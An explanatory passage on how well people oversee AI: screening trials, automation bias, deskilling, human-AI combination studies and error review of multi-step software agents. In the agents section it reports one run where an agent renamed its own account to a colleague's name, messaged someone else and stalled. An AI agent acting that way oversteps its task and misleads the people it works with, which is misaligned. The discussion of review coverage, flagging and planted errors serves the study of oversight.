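Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, also provide a way to count misses without planting test cases. A screening programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers it finds divided by that number plus the interval cancers. This is an imperfect measure of misses because some interval cancers start growing after the screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used this measure in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists to detect suspicious findings. The table adds detection and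 workload figures from a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Result | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
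| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial's main purpose was to show that their rate was not meaningfully higher with AI, and it did.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group. AI-supported screening therefore found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or lead to treatment of some cancers that would never have done harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

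A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologist contributes to AI-supported screening. It mainly compares AI with a second radiologist. For most women, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and screening did at least as well. The remaining radiologist may have caught many of the AI's mistakes or very few, so the trial cannot show what would happen if hospitals removed that radiologist too.

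A third group with no radiologist would answer the question, but few hospitals would agree to run one on current evidence. Hospitals could instead record what the AI would have decided alone and compare it with the final decision. This would reveal harmful overrides only slowly, because if a radiologist wrongly dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged, nobody would know until the cancer appeared later.

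### AI alone and AI with a clinician

When researchers set the AI's threshold in the Norwegian data so that it raised as many false alarms as the first of the two radiologists, it detected 68.3 per cent of the cancers and the radiologist detected 68.6 per cent. The two radiologists together found 69 cancers that the AI had not given its top score, and missed 122 that had received it. The AI and the radiologists could therefore each have caught cancers that the other missed, although acting on every top score would have meant recalling many healthy women.

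A clinician's ability to catch an AI's misses depends on whether the clinician sees the AI's output first. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British radiologists and other screen readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers saw the same cases both ways, so a harder mix of cancers cannot explain the difference. An analyst who tested the readers only without the AI would have estimated their coverage of its misses at nearly twice the value measured with it. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than normal, so the size of the drop may differ in clinics.

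Wrong prompts can do as much harm as missing ones. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. Bad advice misled other physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with how people take advice than with AI.

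One way to protect a reader's judgement is to hide the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. A high enough score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The score can still influence the radiologists in that discussion, and this method saves less work than the Swedish arrangement because two people still read every mammogram.

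### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who work with AI may also become worse at working without it. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues looked at how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some procedures without it. Sánchez reports that when working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced, but in only 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

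Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study only compared two periods, so other changes could explain it. For example, doctors may have kept the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients. Sánchez found no other study that measured loss of skill directly, and calls the result an early signal.

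Two randomized trials found that AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while doctors were using it. If gains of this size and the loss of unassisted skill seen in Poland occurred in the same clinic, AI would lower the overall detection rate only if doctors worked without it in more than about 60 to 70 per cent of procedures. But unassisted skill matters more for a doctor monitoring the AI, who has to rely on that skill when the AI misses something.

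Loss of skill also distorts later measurements. If a hospital compared doctors' performance with and without AI after their unaided skill had declined, it would find a larger benefit from AI. In Poland, the unaided detection rate used for comparison would have been 22.4 per cent instead of 28.4, adding six percentage points to the apparent benefit even if doctors using AI found no more adenomas than before.

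### When people improve on AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Human with AI, compared with | Average g |
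|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse.

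Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The earlier formula for the human contribution can be used here by counting wrong answers instead of accidents. The AI made 27 errors per 100 items. With people involved, there were 31 errors on the reviews, a human contribution of minus 4, and 10 on the birds, a contribution of 17. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors on the birds, so their coverage was at least 63 per cent. It could have been higher, because they may also have changed some of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

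Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This seems likely, and it is a problem for oversight of very capable systems, because the overseer will often be worse at the task than the system. Giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The average should not decide whether a particular system needs a monitor, because results varied widely between experiments and most experiments counted every error equally. A safety monitor may be worth having to catch one rare disaster, even if they also make several trivial mistakes. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could be due to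 chance. Results were better for tasks such as writing or making images than for choosing between set options.

Newer evidence on diagnosis fits the pattern. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and half of the physicians had access to OpenAI's model GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, about 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trial used only six written cases and did not establish why the model helped the physicians so little. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions.

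Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks, such as finding adenomas, but has not been shown to help with open-ended diagnosis. This does not contradict the meta-analysis, because the detection trials compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, not with AI alone. A clinician can also check a highlighted spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

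### Reviewing software agents

Software agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and sending messages. A person can approve each step, watch and interrupt, or review the result at the end. A person can catch different errors with each option, because an early mistake may not become visible until much later.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error.

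In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, so a person who had to approve every action would have had about 13 seconds for each. Only two of the actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. Asking for approval of only those two would have left far more time for each decision, and the actions the reviewer needed to catch would no longer have been rare among the requests.

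A reviewer who saw only the outcome would have learned that the task had failed, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agents to their state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Early review can therefore prevent harm that a later reviewer would find only after it had happened.

The findings are partly encouraging because a person who read the full record would often have had the information needed to catch the error. But Claude, an AI model, traced the errors knowing that every run had failed. A reviewer who reads mostly successful runs has to notice the same evidence without knowing that anything is wrong, and people miss the most under those conditions.

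The amount of review needed for a given reliability follows from three numbers. If an agent gets a share e of its tasks wrong, a share s of those failures reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer has coverage c, then the share of tasks that are still wrong after review is:

e × (1 − s × c)

For an agent that fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, this gives:

| What people review | Still wrong if reviewers catch 70% | Still wrong if they catch 90% |
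|---|---|---|
| Every task | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Half the tasks, chosen at random | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Only tasks where something raised a flag (31% of failures) | 7.8% | 7.2% |

A company that wanted at most 1 per cent of tasks to be wrong would need people to review everything and catch 90 per cent of the errors. Reviewing only what the system flags saves a lot of work, but the reviewer, like any approver, never sees the failures that the system does not recognise. The 31 per cent comes from one small sample of failures and will differ for other agents. The table also leaves out correct work that reviewers spoil, although the hotel reviews suggest that this happens.

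A second reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors would cut the error rate left after full review from 3.0 to 0.9 per cent if the two reviewers' misses were independent. A company could test for independence by planting errors and counting how many both reviewers miss.

### The Dagstuhl framework

The oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It sets out three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The average combination of human and AI in the meta-analysis failed the third standard but might still have met the second.

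Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell signs of trouble from normal variation. The person must have the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at the time. An organisation can use these requirements to find out why its reviewers miss planted errors. For example, if reviewers never open the record containing the evidence, training them to interpret it better will not help.

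The framework also distinguishes between people who check individual outputs, people who watch for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Sánchez's review illustrates the need for the second group with a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not have calculated either figure from their own experience.

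Gaube and colleagues provide a template for putting the framework into practice. An organisation uses it to write down the task, the risks, who oversees what, and what those people can do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other.

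The template can expose such gaps before anyone gets hurt, but a completed form does not show that oversight works. It requires measurable results, such as lower error rates, without specifying how to obtain them or what level is good enough. Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight among the unsolved problems. For reviewers who handle many similar items, planted errors could supply much of the missing data, namely the share of errors they catch and how often they change a correct answer.
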